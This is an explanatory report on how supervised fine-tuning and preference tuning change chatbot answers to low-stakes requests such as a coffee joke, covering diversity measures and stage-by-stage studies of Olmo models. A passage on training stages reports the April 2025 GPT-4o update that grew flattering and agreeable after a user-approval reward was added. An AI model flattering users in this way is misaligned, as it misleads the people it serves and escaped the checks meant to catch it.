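# How preference tuning changes AI answers to ordinary, low-stakes requests

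## How assistants are tuned, and what counts as an ordinary request

Preference tuning is the part of a chat assistant's training in which developers push a language model towards answers that people, or models standing in for people, prefer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all had some form of it. It helped turn programs that only continued a text into products that people use for everyday questions. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT. Preference tuning also affects answers to low-stakes requests, such as those for a simple fact, a joke or a short email, and some of its suspected effects there are unwelcome. The request "tell me a joke about coffee" is enough to show how the training works.

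### From text predictor to assistant

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it handles as tokens (words or pieces of words). *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the model predicts the next token from the ones before it, and repeats that step to produce a whole passage. A base model has been trained only to make these predictions, on a very large body of text. Given the coffee prompt, it might produce a joke, but it might equally produce a request for another joke about tea or a forum reply complaining about the question, since any of these could come next on the web.

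In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gave two models the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, stopped after two sentences. The first named Bush, and the second added the unrequested dates of his two terms.

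Post-training is everything developers do to get from the first kind of behaviour to the second. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by existing models, and train the model to imitate those answers token by token. If the collection includes requests for jokes, each followed by one joke and nothing else, the model will learn to treat the coffee prompt as a request and answer it in that form. But each example shows only one acceptable answer, not which other answers would have been worse.

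Preference tuning supplies that information. The model writes two coffee jokes, say a one-line pun about a mug and a longer story about a man who orders decaf, and a person or another model marks the better one. Comparisons suit this task because most people can choose between two jokes, though few could define a good one. Lambert points out that many goals are similarly easy for people to judge but hard to write down as an exact reward.

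Developers can use the comparisons in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model to score answers by how much people would prefer them, usually by further training the SFT model on the comparisons. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred joke relative to the rejected one. Both methods normally include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

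SFT compares the model's predictions with an example one token at a time, whereas preference tuning rewards or penalises a whole answer. It therefore also rewards or penalises whatever swayed the judge, which can include the answer's length, tone and layout as well as its content. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style and of "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

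Commercial developers combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes, and the model became noticeably more inclined to flatter and agree. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after starting to release it. Its early view was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Tests that would catch a fall in ability can evidently miss a change in manner. Before the release, the standard evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed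 to like it. Only some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running a piece of code. No program can check whether a coffee joke is funny, so this stage does not train the joke directly, but it does change the network that produces the joke. The stage has also grown. By Lambert's figures, the developers of DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the base model, and post-training compute has risen a great deal since. If a finished assistant tells jokes differently from its base model, the cause could be SFT, preference tuning, RLVR or some combination, and researchers can only tell which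 by comparing versions saved between the stages.

### Sampling and temperature

At each step, a trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one, normally at random in proportion to those probabilities. Two people who ask for a joke in the same words can therefore get different jokes. To find out how much the answers vary, researchers send the same prompt many times in fresh conversations and compare the answers. They need many answers because someone who gets one joke about coffee cannot tell whether the next ninety-nine people would get it too.

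Temperature is a setting that controls how often these draws pick less likely tokens. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose a model gives three possible openings for the joke probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, and after rescaling they become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%, making the most likely opening even more likely. A temperature of 2 brings them closer together, at 41.5%, 32.2% and 26.3%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token every time.

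Tuning changes the model's probabilities, and temperature then adjusts them when someone uses the model. In an invented example, if tuning left one opening with a 98% probability and the only alternative with 2%, a temperature of 2 would still produce the more likely opening 87.5% of the time. Comparing a base model sampled at one temperature with an assistant sampled at another is not fair, since some of the difference between them may come from the temperature setting.

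### Three kinds of ordinary request

An ordinary request is a common, low-stakes prompt. Some are closed, meaning that one short answer is enough. "Who was president after Lincoln?" is an example from OpenAI's instructions to the software that sorts ChatGPT messages. Others are underspecified, meaning that the right answer depends on something the user left out. "Write a short email to my landlord about the heating" could call for a polite first enquiry or an angry fourth complaint, so the assistant has to guess, ask, or write something bland enough to fit both. The request for a coffee joke is open-ended, because many different answers would be good and the user has no useful detail to add.

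These categories overlap. "How can I improve my sleep?" has many good answers, but the best one depends on the person, so it is both open-ended and underspecified. Usage data offer a roughly similar distinction. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, used a classifier to rate from 1 to 5 how much each conversation left for the model to decide. Calculations, translations and question-answering scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations were among the highest. However, that scale measures how much work the user hands over, which can be very little even when the choice of answers is very wide, as with a request for a joke.

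### What people ask for

The largest published source on chatbot use is OpenAI's Signals data, which covers a million ChatGPT messages a month, sorted into the categories from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025). *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical guidance was the largest category in September 2026, with 28.1% of messages. It includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Writing, which includes editing, translation, fiction and personal messages, made up 21.4%, down from 34.1% in July 2024. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that looking things up accounted for about one message in five. Together, these three categories made up around 70% of messages, while programming, mathematics and data analysis together made up 4.6%.

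OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex from those figures, and warns that they probably understate business and technical use. The omission matters little for a question about everyday requests.

Other collections give different proportions, mostly because they sample different users. WildChat is a public archive of conversations from users who received free access to chatbots in return for their logs. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) classified its 37,845 Australian conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. Writing accounted for 33.2% of them, information for 20.2% and practical guidance for only 14.7%. Some 61% were work-related, against 37% in the comparison data from OpenAI. Ma and colleagues caution that WildChat does not represent all ChatGPT use.

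Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five assistants had chosen to share by public link. Information-seeking made up 39.6% of requests on average across the five, but the figure varied widely by platform. It was 34.2% on ChatGPT and 63.3% on Perplexity, which works as a search tool. OpenAI's sample is the better guide to how often people make small requests, such as asking for a synonym, because people presumably share conversations they think are worth showing to someone, and small requests seldom are.

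Claude's users seem more professional, but they also make everyday requests. Anthropic reports that about 35% of weekday conversations and just under 50% of weekend conversations are for personal use. A quarter of these personal conversations produce an explanation, 22% a recommendation, and only 6% a document. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average.

None of this shows what percentage of requests are ordinary. OpenAI labels messages by topic, not by how much the answer matters, so "writing" includes both a birthday greeting and a contract summary. Jokes have no separate label.

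### Common, easy and low-stakes

A request is common if many people make it, easy if a competent model can produce an acceptable answer with little effort, and low-stakes if a poor answer would do the user little harm. People often treat these three properties as the same, and "simple" can mean any of them in a claim such as "tuning changes simple requests most".

Many common requests are not low-stakes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) sorted a dataset of user conversations by topic and found that health was the most common at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4%, while mental health made up another 5.7%. Easy requests can also be high-stakes. The maximum daily dose of a common painkiller is a one-line fact that any current assistant should know, but an error could put someone in hospital. A request for a limerick about a rare moss is low-stakes but uncommon. "Easy" is also ambiguous, since an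 acceptable coffee joke is easy to write but a really funny one is hard.

The three properties would also matter to tuning for different reasons. If answers to common requests changed most, that would probably be because the training data contain many similar prompts. If answers to easy requests changed most, the competing answers might all have been adequate, so the judge had to choose on other grounds. It is harder to see how low stakes alone would make a difference, unless judges take less care over answers that matter little.

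The second of these explanations is why the coffee joke is more than a toy example. A judge comparing two solutions to an equation, one of them wrong, ought to choose on correctness, but a judge comparing two passable jokes has to choose on something else, perhaps a familiar pun, a tidier layout, a friendlier opening or mere length. The reward then comes to favour that feature. Requests that almost any answer would satisfy are therefore a good place to look for side effects of the reward, because differences in ability hardly obscure them. But without a correct answer to score against, researchers can detect a change far more easily than they can show that it is for the worse.

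Preference tuning is suspected of changing answers in four ways. The first is a loss of variety, so that repeating a request brings back much the same answer. The second is a uniform style, with the same layout and tone whatever the user asks and perhaps whichever assistant they use. The third is verbosity, or more length than the request needs. The fourth is hedging, or wording that weakens or qualifies a claim, whether or not there are grounds for doubt.

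A pair of answers in Lambert's book shows what the last three might look like. Asked how to sleep better, an early model answers in one sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine, and a quiet, dark bedroom. A newer model's answer has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a section on daily habits, a rule of thumb, and a closing suggestion to consider seeing a clinician about persistent problems. Lambert calls it the richer answer, and for someone who has slept badly for months it probably is. Someone who only wanted a tip before going to bed might have been better off with the one sentence. The pair isn't evidence about variety, because finding out whether the newer model gives everyone the same list would take repeated samples.

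## What output diversity means and how it is measured

Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ when researchers give it the same prompt repeatedly, for example by asking for a joke a hundred times. The measured diversity depends heavily on which differences the researchers count, since two answers can make the same point in different words, or share nearly every word and contradict each other.

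Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, separate diversity of content (what to say) from diversity of form (how to say it). They asked crowdworkers to answer someone who had missed the first 20 minutes of something. One set of replies ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?", while another included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Both sets vary in form, but only the first varies in content. Tevet and Berant also point out that people can easily reword a single idea but can hardly express a new one without changing the words.

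### Four coffee jokes, measured

Suppose an assistant gives these four answers to "tell me a joke about coffee":

1. Why did the coffee call the police? It got mugged.
2. My espresso phoned 911 after a mugging.
3. Detectives say this latte was the victim of a mugging.
4. Decaf is like a gym membership: I pay for it and nothing happens.

Most people would count two jokes here, one of them told three ways.

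Lexical diversity is variety of wording. The usual measure, distinct-*n*, is the number of different n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) divided by the total number of n-grams. It detects copying but not paraphrase. Ignoring punctuation, the four jokes contain 36 two-word runs, and 35 of them are different because only "a mugging" appears twice. Distinct-2 is therefore 35/36, or 0.97, nearly the maximum. If the assistant had told the first joke three times word for word and then the decaf joke, distinct-2 would have been 21/39, or 0.54.

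Distinct-*n* also tends to fall as answers get longer, because words like "the" keep coming back. That is awkward for anyone comparing a terse model with a wordy one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use a corrected version called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). If the answers contain *T* n-grams, of which *U* are different, and the model's vocabulary has *V* entries, then

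EAD = *U* / [*V* × (1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*T*)]

The denominator is the average number of different items in *T* random draws from the vocabulary. For four short jokes, the correction makes almost no difference.

Semantic diversity is variety of meaning, and researchers usually estimate it with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity compares two lists and equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Karouzos and colleagues average the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers and subtract the result from 1.

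An ideal embedding model would give two tellings of the same joke a similarity of 1 and two different jokes a similarity of 0. The four joke answers make six pairs. The three pairs of mugging jokes would have a distance of 0 and the three pairs that include the decaf joke would have a distance of 1, so the average distance would be 0.5. For the three mugging jokes alone, the average distance would be 0, although their distinct-2 is still 0.96.

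Logical diversity depends on whether the answers contradict one another. "Coffee after lunch will keep you awake" and "Coffee after lunch won't keep you awake" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may well be close, but they can't both be right. Karouzos and colleagues use a natural language inference classifier, which estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, they subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average the result over both directions. They then subtract the average over all pairs from 1. A score near 0 means that the answers imply one another, a score near 1 that they are logically neutral, and a score above 1 that on balance they conflict. A high score doesn't show whether a model expresses several real positions or is merely inconsistent.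 The measure also suits jokes poorly, because a pun about a mug neither supports nor contradicts a remark about decaf.

The Vendi score expresses diversity as a count, the effective number of different answers. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where the effective number of species depends on how many species there are and on how evenly the population divides among them. To calculate the score for *n* answers:

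- Put the similarity of every pair into an *n* × *n* table *K*, with 1s on the diagonal.
- Divide the table by *n* and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they work like shares of the sample.
- Take the exponential of their Shannon entropy: VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), counting 0 ln 0 as 0.

With the ideal similarities, the four jokes give eigenvalues of 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0. The entropy is −(3/4) ln(3/4) − (1/4) ln(1/4) ≈ 0.562, and its exponential is 1.75. The score is below 2 because one joke appears three times and the other once; two tellings of each would give exactly 2. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) states that a set with a score of *v* is as diverse as *v* completely dissimilar samples.

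| Four answers | Distinct-2 | Mean semantic distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging joke three times word for word, plus decaf | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Mugging joke in three wordings, plus decaf | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Four unrelated jokes | close to 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Real embeddings rarely give similarities of exactly 0 or 1. If the three mugging jokes had a similarity of 0.9 to one another instead of 1, the Vendi score would rise to 2.18. If the mugging jokes were identical in meaning but the decaf joke had a similarity of 0.5 to each of them, since all four are about coffee, the score would fall to 1.58. Friedman and Dieng leave the choice of similarity function to the user, which makes the score flexible, but "1.8 different answers" can then mean different things in different studies. The number of samples also matters, because the score can never exceed it.

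### Within a prompt, across prompts and between models

All the figures so far describe repeated answers to one prompt. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, draw 16 answers to each prompt, calculate every measure for that prompt alone, and then average over the prompts. Kirk and Mediratta, in slides comparing RLHF with SFT, call this per-input diversity and distinguish it from cross-input diversity, which is variety among answers to different prompts. An assistant could give many different jokes when asked repeatedly for one about coffee, yet open every reply with "Sure! Here's one", whether the user wanted a joke, a recipe or an email. It would have high per-input diversity on the coffee prompt but low cross-input diversity, at least in how its replies begin.

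Similarity between models is separate from variety within one model. If one assistant always tells the mugging joke and another always tells the decaf joke, neither has any variety, but the two are not alike. Two assistants that both draw evenly on the same fifty jokes would each be varied, but nobody could tell them apart by their jokes.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, put the within-model and between-model distances on one scale. For any measure of difference, they calculate the average distance between two answers from the same model (*D*_intra), between answers from different models to the same prompt (*D*_inter), and between random answers drawn from all prompts and models (*D*_random). Then

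*N* = (*D*_random − *D*_inter) / (*D*_random − *D*_intra)

An *N* of 1 means that switching models changes the answer no more than asking the same model again, and an *N* of 0 means that answers from different models differ as much as two answers picked at random. Because *N* can fall either when different models' answers become less alike or when each model becomes more repetitive, Qiu and colleagues track the two distances separately over time.

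### How well the measures match human judgement

Tevet and Berant tested the measures on answers whose diversity they already knew. Crowdworkers wrote five answers to a prompt that differed as much as possible in content, then picked one and reworded it five times. A good measure of content diversity should score the original five above the rewordings. When the task was to complete a three-word opening, the best possible cut-off on distinct-*n* sorted 68% of the sets correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Sentence embeddings sorted 81% correctly, and human ratings of diversity 89%.

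In another test, Tevet and Berant varied the temperature of the language model GPT-2. Distinct-*n* followed the temperature more closely than human ratings did (rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.79, where 1 means identical order). They concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of the text. GPT-2 is now very old, but the result is a reason to be wary of a high lexical score from a model running at a high temperature.

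Embeddings did well in the rewording test, but workers had written those texts specifically to separate meaning from wording, and each was only about a sentence long. Qiu and colleagues tested chatbot answers, which are often much longer. They took 90 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, covering a wide range of embedding similarity, and edited some of them to vary the layout while keeping the content. Eight annotators rated the pairs on a five-point scale, with three rating each pair. They first rated overall similarity. They were told that content, layout, wording and tone might shape their impression, but were asked not to rate these separately. A day later, with new instructions, they rated the same pairs for similarity of meaning and similarity of form.

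The overall ratings correlated more strongly with meaning (0.714 after controlling for form) than with form (0.326 after controlling for meaning). The similarity of whole-answer embeddings had a correlation of only 0.417 with meaning ratings. Using the same embedding model to match each sentence in one answer with its closest counterpart in the other, in both directions, raised the correlation to 0.606, so the difference comes from comparing sentences instead of whole answers. Embedding similarity had no statistically significant correlation with form ratings (0.140). Those ratings correlated more strongly with simpler features, such as whether both answers used lists (0.590) and how close they were in length (0.412).

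For example, two answers explaining what a linear graph is had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the annotators gave them an average of 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form. The longer answer correctly stated that the two end points have one connection each. The shorter one gave every point two connections, which describes a closed loop and contradicts its own example. Whole-answer embeddings seem to respond mainly to the subject, which was the same in both answers.

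The gap between 0.417 and 0.606 is less certain than it looks, because the 95% intervals (0.220 to 0.586 and 0.462 to 0.722) overlap. Qiu and colleagues describe the sentence-level figure only as "numerically higher". The annotators also agreed much less about meaning than about form (0.329 against 0.606, where 1 is perfect agreement), which limits how closely any automatic measure can match their ratings of meaning. Two simple measures of word overlap correlated with judged meaning at 0.538 and 0.525, higher than the embeddings did, which is surprising given Tevet and Berant's result. This is probably because chatbots don't deliberately reword a repeated idea, as the crowdworkers did, so answers that share content usually share some wording too.

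Even so, the study weakens some conclusions based on embeddings alone. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, so high similarity between them is weak evidence that they make the same points. Embeddings are also nearly useless for telling whether answers have become more alike in layout or length. Comparisons before and after tuning are more reliable. If researchers use the same prompts and embedding model throughout, a large fall in semantic diversity probably reflects a real change, but they need other measures to describe what the answers have lost. Qiu and colleagues themselves got opposite results from embeddings and finer measures when they compared models from different years.

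Some methods don't use embeddings. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, describe two. In NoveltyBench, a set of tests, a trained classifier groups functionally equivalent answers and researchers count the groups. The classifier is right about 79% of the time. The paper's own method gives a base model all the answers in sequence and records how well it predicts the last one. If the earlier answers make the last one easy to predict, the set is repetitive. On Tevet and Berant's data, this method sorted 84.6% of the sets correctly on its best task, compared with 89.7% for sentence embeddings.

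No amount of random text helps to predict the next piece, so this method alone would rate pure noise as extremely diverse. Khoriaty and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the score by a measure of how plausible each answer is on its own. Poor answers can also make the older measures less accurate. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that the accuracy of n-gram measures fell below 40% on low-quality sets of answers, while content-based measures stayed accurate.

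### When variety is a fault

A model that gives several different answers to "what is 12 times 12" is making mistakes. Suppose that, in 16 tries, a base model gives 144 ten times and six different wrong numbers, while the tuned model gives 144 every time. If only identical numbers count as similar, the Vendi score falls from 3.8 to 1, even though the user has lost only wrong answers. When a request has a checkable answer, researchers can discard the wrong answers and measure the variety among the rest, but they can't do this for a request such as a joke about coffee.

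Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that variety is good or bad only in relation to what a task is for, and distinguishes four contexts:

- In a factual context the aim is a correct answer, so differences in substance are errors. Differences in wording are harmless: "144" and "It's 144" are equally good.
- In an interactional context the aim is to be useful and engaging. Brainstorming and creative writing benefit from variety, although personal recommendations also need to stay consistent with the user's tastes.
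- In a societal context the aim is fair representation. If every story about an unspecified person features someone from the majority group, each story may be fine while the collection leaves everyone else out.
- In a safety context the aim is reliable behaviour, so a model should withhold a dangerous dose however the user phrases the question.

The coffee joke is clearly interactional and the multiplication is clearly factual, but many ordinary requests belong to more than one context. Dhingra gives the example of someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The drug facts and dose warnings should be the same every time, while the range of treatments should be wide. A single diversity score for the whole answer would mix these two requirements. Other requests seem to have only one correct answer but have more. Dhingra notes that "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?"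 has two correct answers, Joe Biden until 20 January and Donald Trump afterwards, so a model that always names only one of them is consistent but incomplete.

Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures capture statistical spread, not which perspectives are present, so a high score is not much reassurance when the concern is societal. A model could vary its answers a great deal and still never express a minority view that many people hold, or vary them little and keep the differences that matter.

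Dhingra also separates variety across answers from variety within one answer. If an assistant gives everyone who asks about sleep the same list of ten tips, its output diversity is close to zero, but each user sees more options than they would from an assistant that offered one tip at random. Dhingra reads earlier studies as showing that current models tend to give a single answer that covers several views. That may be a reasonable exchange for advice, but when someone asks for one coffee joke, the answer contains only that joke, so variety within the answer can't make up for the lack of variety across answers.

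## How much diversity tuning removes, and at which stage

Most studies that compare assistants with their base models find that the assistants' answers vary less. Researchers disagree more about which stage of post-training is responsible, and about whether the lost answers were any good.

### An early dispute over RLHF

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an early post on this question published on the forum LessWrong in 2022, janus compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied, with small changes of wording, that the question had no single answer. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly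 favored 97.

Raising the temperature did not help. At 1.4 the answers to the question about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon became incoherent. When one token has nearly all the probability, a temperature high enough to produce sensible alternatives also produces nonsense.

The post and its title originally blamed RLHF. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. According to a reply on the same forum, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, a form of SFT.

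The reply tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts, the base model's probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the two tuned models. The reply also argued that there was no strong reason to expect RLHF to reduce diversity more than ordinary fine-tuning, because RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model and ordinary fine-tuning normally doesn't.

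This was thin evidence, since all four prompts asked for a random number. The reply later cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which showed that RLHF made a model's probabilities more concentrated. One commenter also objected to measuring the spread of next-token probabilities, because a model might have many options at each word and still end every story with a wedding party. The same commenter found that text-davinci-003 stuck to one kind of poem much more than text-davinci-002 did. Still, the exchange showed that a model can become very repetitive without reinforcement learning.

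Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text, using SFT and then PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. According to Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, the PPO summaries were less varied than the SFT summaries, both in wording and by a neural measure of similarity. Karouzos and colleagues add that diversity fell both among responses to the same prompt and across responses to different prompts. The comparison can't show how much diversity SFT had already removed, because it starts from an SFT model. Karouzos and colleagues also cite later studies of other tasks that found different stages responsible, one attributing a loss of variety in stories to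 DPO and another attributing a loss in reasoning problems to SFT.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, studied a different kind of variety, the differences between simulated individuals. Some social scientists want to use language models in place of human subjects, which would require the simulated people to differ from one another as real people do. Random variation isn't enough for this, because if every simulated person draws from the same spread of answers, the answers can vary widely without the people being distinct individuals.

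To separate the two, Murthy and colleagues asked each simulated person twice for the colour that went best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". They used 199 words and 150 simulated people. For each word, they calculated how far apart one person's two colours were (Δ*E*_internal) and how far apart different people's colours were (Δ*E*_population). The score for a word is the average over people of

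|Δ*E*_internal − Δ*E*_population| / √2

A higher score means more distinct individuals. Human subjects scored 15.82. A second test used questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch to estimate the probability that a group held more than one concept of each word. For human subjects, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

None of the ten models came close to human diversity, even at high temperatures or when told to play people of various ages, places and jobs. Models with preference tuning were generally less diverse than their counterparts without it. However, some of the five pairs differ in more than preference tuning. In one, the model without it was the base model, so the difference also includes the effect of SFT. In two others, Hugging Face tuned one model and Mistral or Google tuned the other, so the example answers used in SFT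 probably differed too.

### Thirteen versions of one model

Karouzos and colleagues could separate the stages much better because they used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the training data and the versions saved between stages. They tested 13 versions, all with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the other 12 came from three lines of training:

- The three Think models reason in writing before they answer. SFT used about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts.
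- The three Instruct models answer directly. SFT used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO used about 260,000 pairs, and the last stage was the same as for Think.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction-following or a general set of tasks.

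The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, general instructions, stories and questions on contested topics. For most tasks, Karouzos and colleagues used 500 prompts and generated 16 answers to each. They removed the Think models' written reasoning before measuring, so the results apply only to the final answers.

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over all 15 tasks.

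| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both finished assistants keep about a third of the base model's semantic diversity. The average Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers, falls from about 3.4 to about 1.8 out of 16. For stories, which varied most before tuning, it falls from 6.9 to 2.6.

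Variety of wording, by contrast, rose on many tasks. The lexical diversity of the Think model's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model may have often repeated itself within a story, which would lower its lexical score and explain part of the rise. Still, someone who measured only wording would have concluded that tuning made the stories more varied.

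On contested topics, the finished Think model's answers still contradicted one another on balance, scoring 1.04 on the logical measure, where 1 is neutral. The Instruct model's answers scored 0.95, so on balance they did not. The Think model's contradictions may only be inconsistency.

The averages give a misleading picture of ordinary requests, though, because DPO's large effect in the Instruct line comes mostly from other tasks. It removed 53% of base diversity on one set of news summaries, 63% on predicting what a program will output and 42% on algebra. The results look different on the four tasks most like everyday use:

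| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | −56 | −7 | −47 | −15 |
| WildBench (difficult requests from real users) | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |
| PRISM (contested topics) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |

On these tasks, SFT removed far more diversity than DPO in both lines. This counts against the idea that preference tuning is the main cause of repetitive answers to everyday requests. At least for Olmo 3, most of the variety was gone before any training on comparisons began. Memorised test prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears in the three tasks that have almost no overlap with the training data. Only WildBench overlaps considerably.

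### What the stage figures can and can't tell us

The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model that had just finished SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had 38% of the base diversity left, and further SFT on the broader set of examples brought this back up to 62%. The 38% loss in the table is therefore the net result of a 62-point fall and a 24-point recovery. DPO then removed 23 points, much of it variety that the second round of SFT had restored.

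The same method lowered diversity once and raised it once, which suggests that the training examples matter more than the method itself. Karouzos and colleagues think the two teacher models wrote such similar answers that the Think model learned a narrow range from them. They also warn that some of the recovery may come from retraining a collapsed model, whatever the data. Nobody trained an Instruct model directly from the base, so we can't test this with the released versions. Diversity also recovered unevenly, rising from 44% to 53% of the base level on Alpaca but falling further on WildBench, from 48% to 39%.

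If DPO removes a lot of diversity only when SFT has left a lot, the loss at each stage depends partly on the order of the stages. Karouzos and colleagues explain this by the size of DPO's training signal. When a model already gives nearly the same answer every time, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to that answer, so the signal is small. A more varied model still has unusual answers that DPO can make less likely. The 4% in the Think line therefore doesn't show that DPO is harmless.

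The 93% for RL-Zero needs similar caution. Training changed these models much less, and they were much less useful. They answered between 50% and 61% of school mathematics problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think, 80% for Instruct and 56% for the base model. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, so their writing had hardly improved. They were also trained with RLVR, so the results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning from human preferences.

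Although the average was high, three of the six RL-Zero models kept only 49% to 56% of the base model's diversity on Alpaca. One of those three, trained with general rewards, won 77% of comparisons with the base model on the same task, so its answers became better and less varied without any SFT or DPO.

The sampling settings may also have affected the results. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. When they sampled the base model at its recommended settings, its semantic diversity was 0.368 instead of 0.323. The lower temperature therefore reduced the base model's diversity, but far less than SFT did. If anything, the main results slightly understate the loss relative to a base model at its recommended settings. The check didn't include the tuned models, so it doesn't show how varied their answers would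 be at 1.0.

### Other models and other data

Khoriaty and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the older OLMo 2, which was trained in a single sequence from base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. They drew ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1.0 and scored them with their own prediction-based measure. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and NoveltyBench, a set chosen to allow many different answers.

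| Stage | AlpacaEval | NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Diversity fell at every stage. SFT accounted for about three quarters of the total drop on AlpacaEval and just over 60% on NoveltyBench. DPO accounted for most of the rest, and the last stage for very little. These results agree well with the Olmo 3 results for everyday tasks, even though the temperature and diversity measure were different.

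The paper reports that the falls in diversity at SFT and DPO are statistically significant on both sets of prompts. But its table gives a corrected *p*-value of 1.0 for the DPO step on AlpacaEval, which would mean no evidence of a fall. That entry is probably a mistake, given the reported size and consistency of the effect over 150 prompts.

Two features of the design could affect how much diversity SFT appears to remove. The base model received each prompt as plain text, while the tuned models received it in their chat format. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues (2025), who attribute some loss of diversity to chat formats themselves, so part of the apparent effect of SFT may come from the format. Khoriaty and colleagues also cut all the answers to a prompt to the same length, which was often short. A stock opening such as "Sure! Here's one" would therefore affect measured diversity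 more than it would in a full answer.

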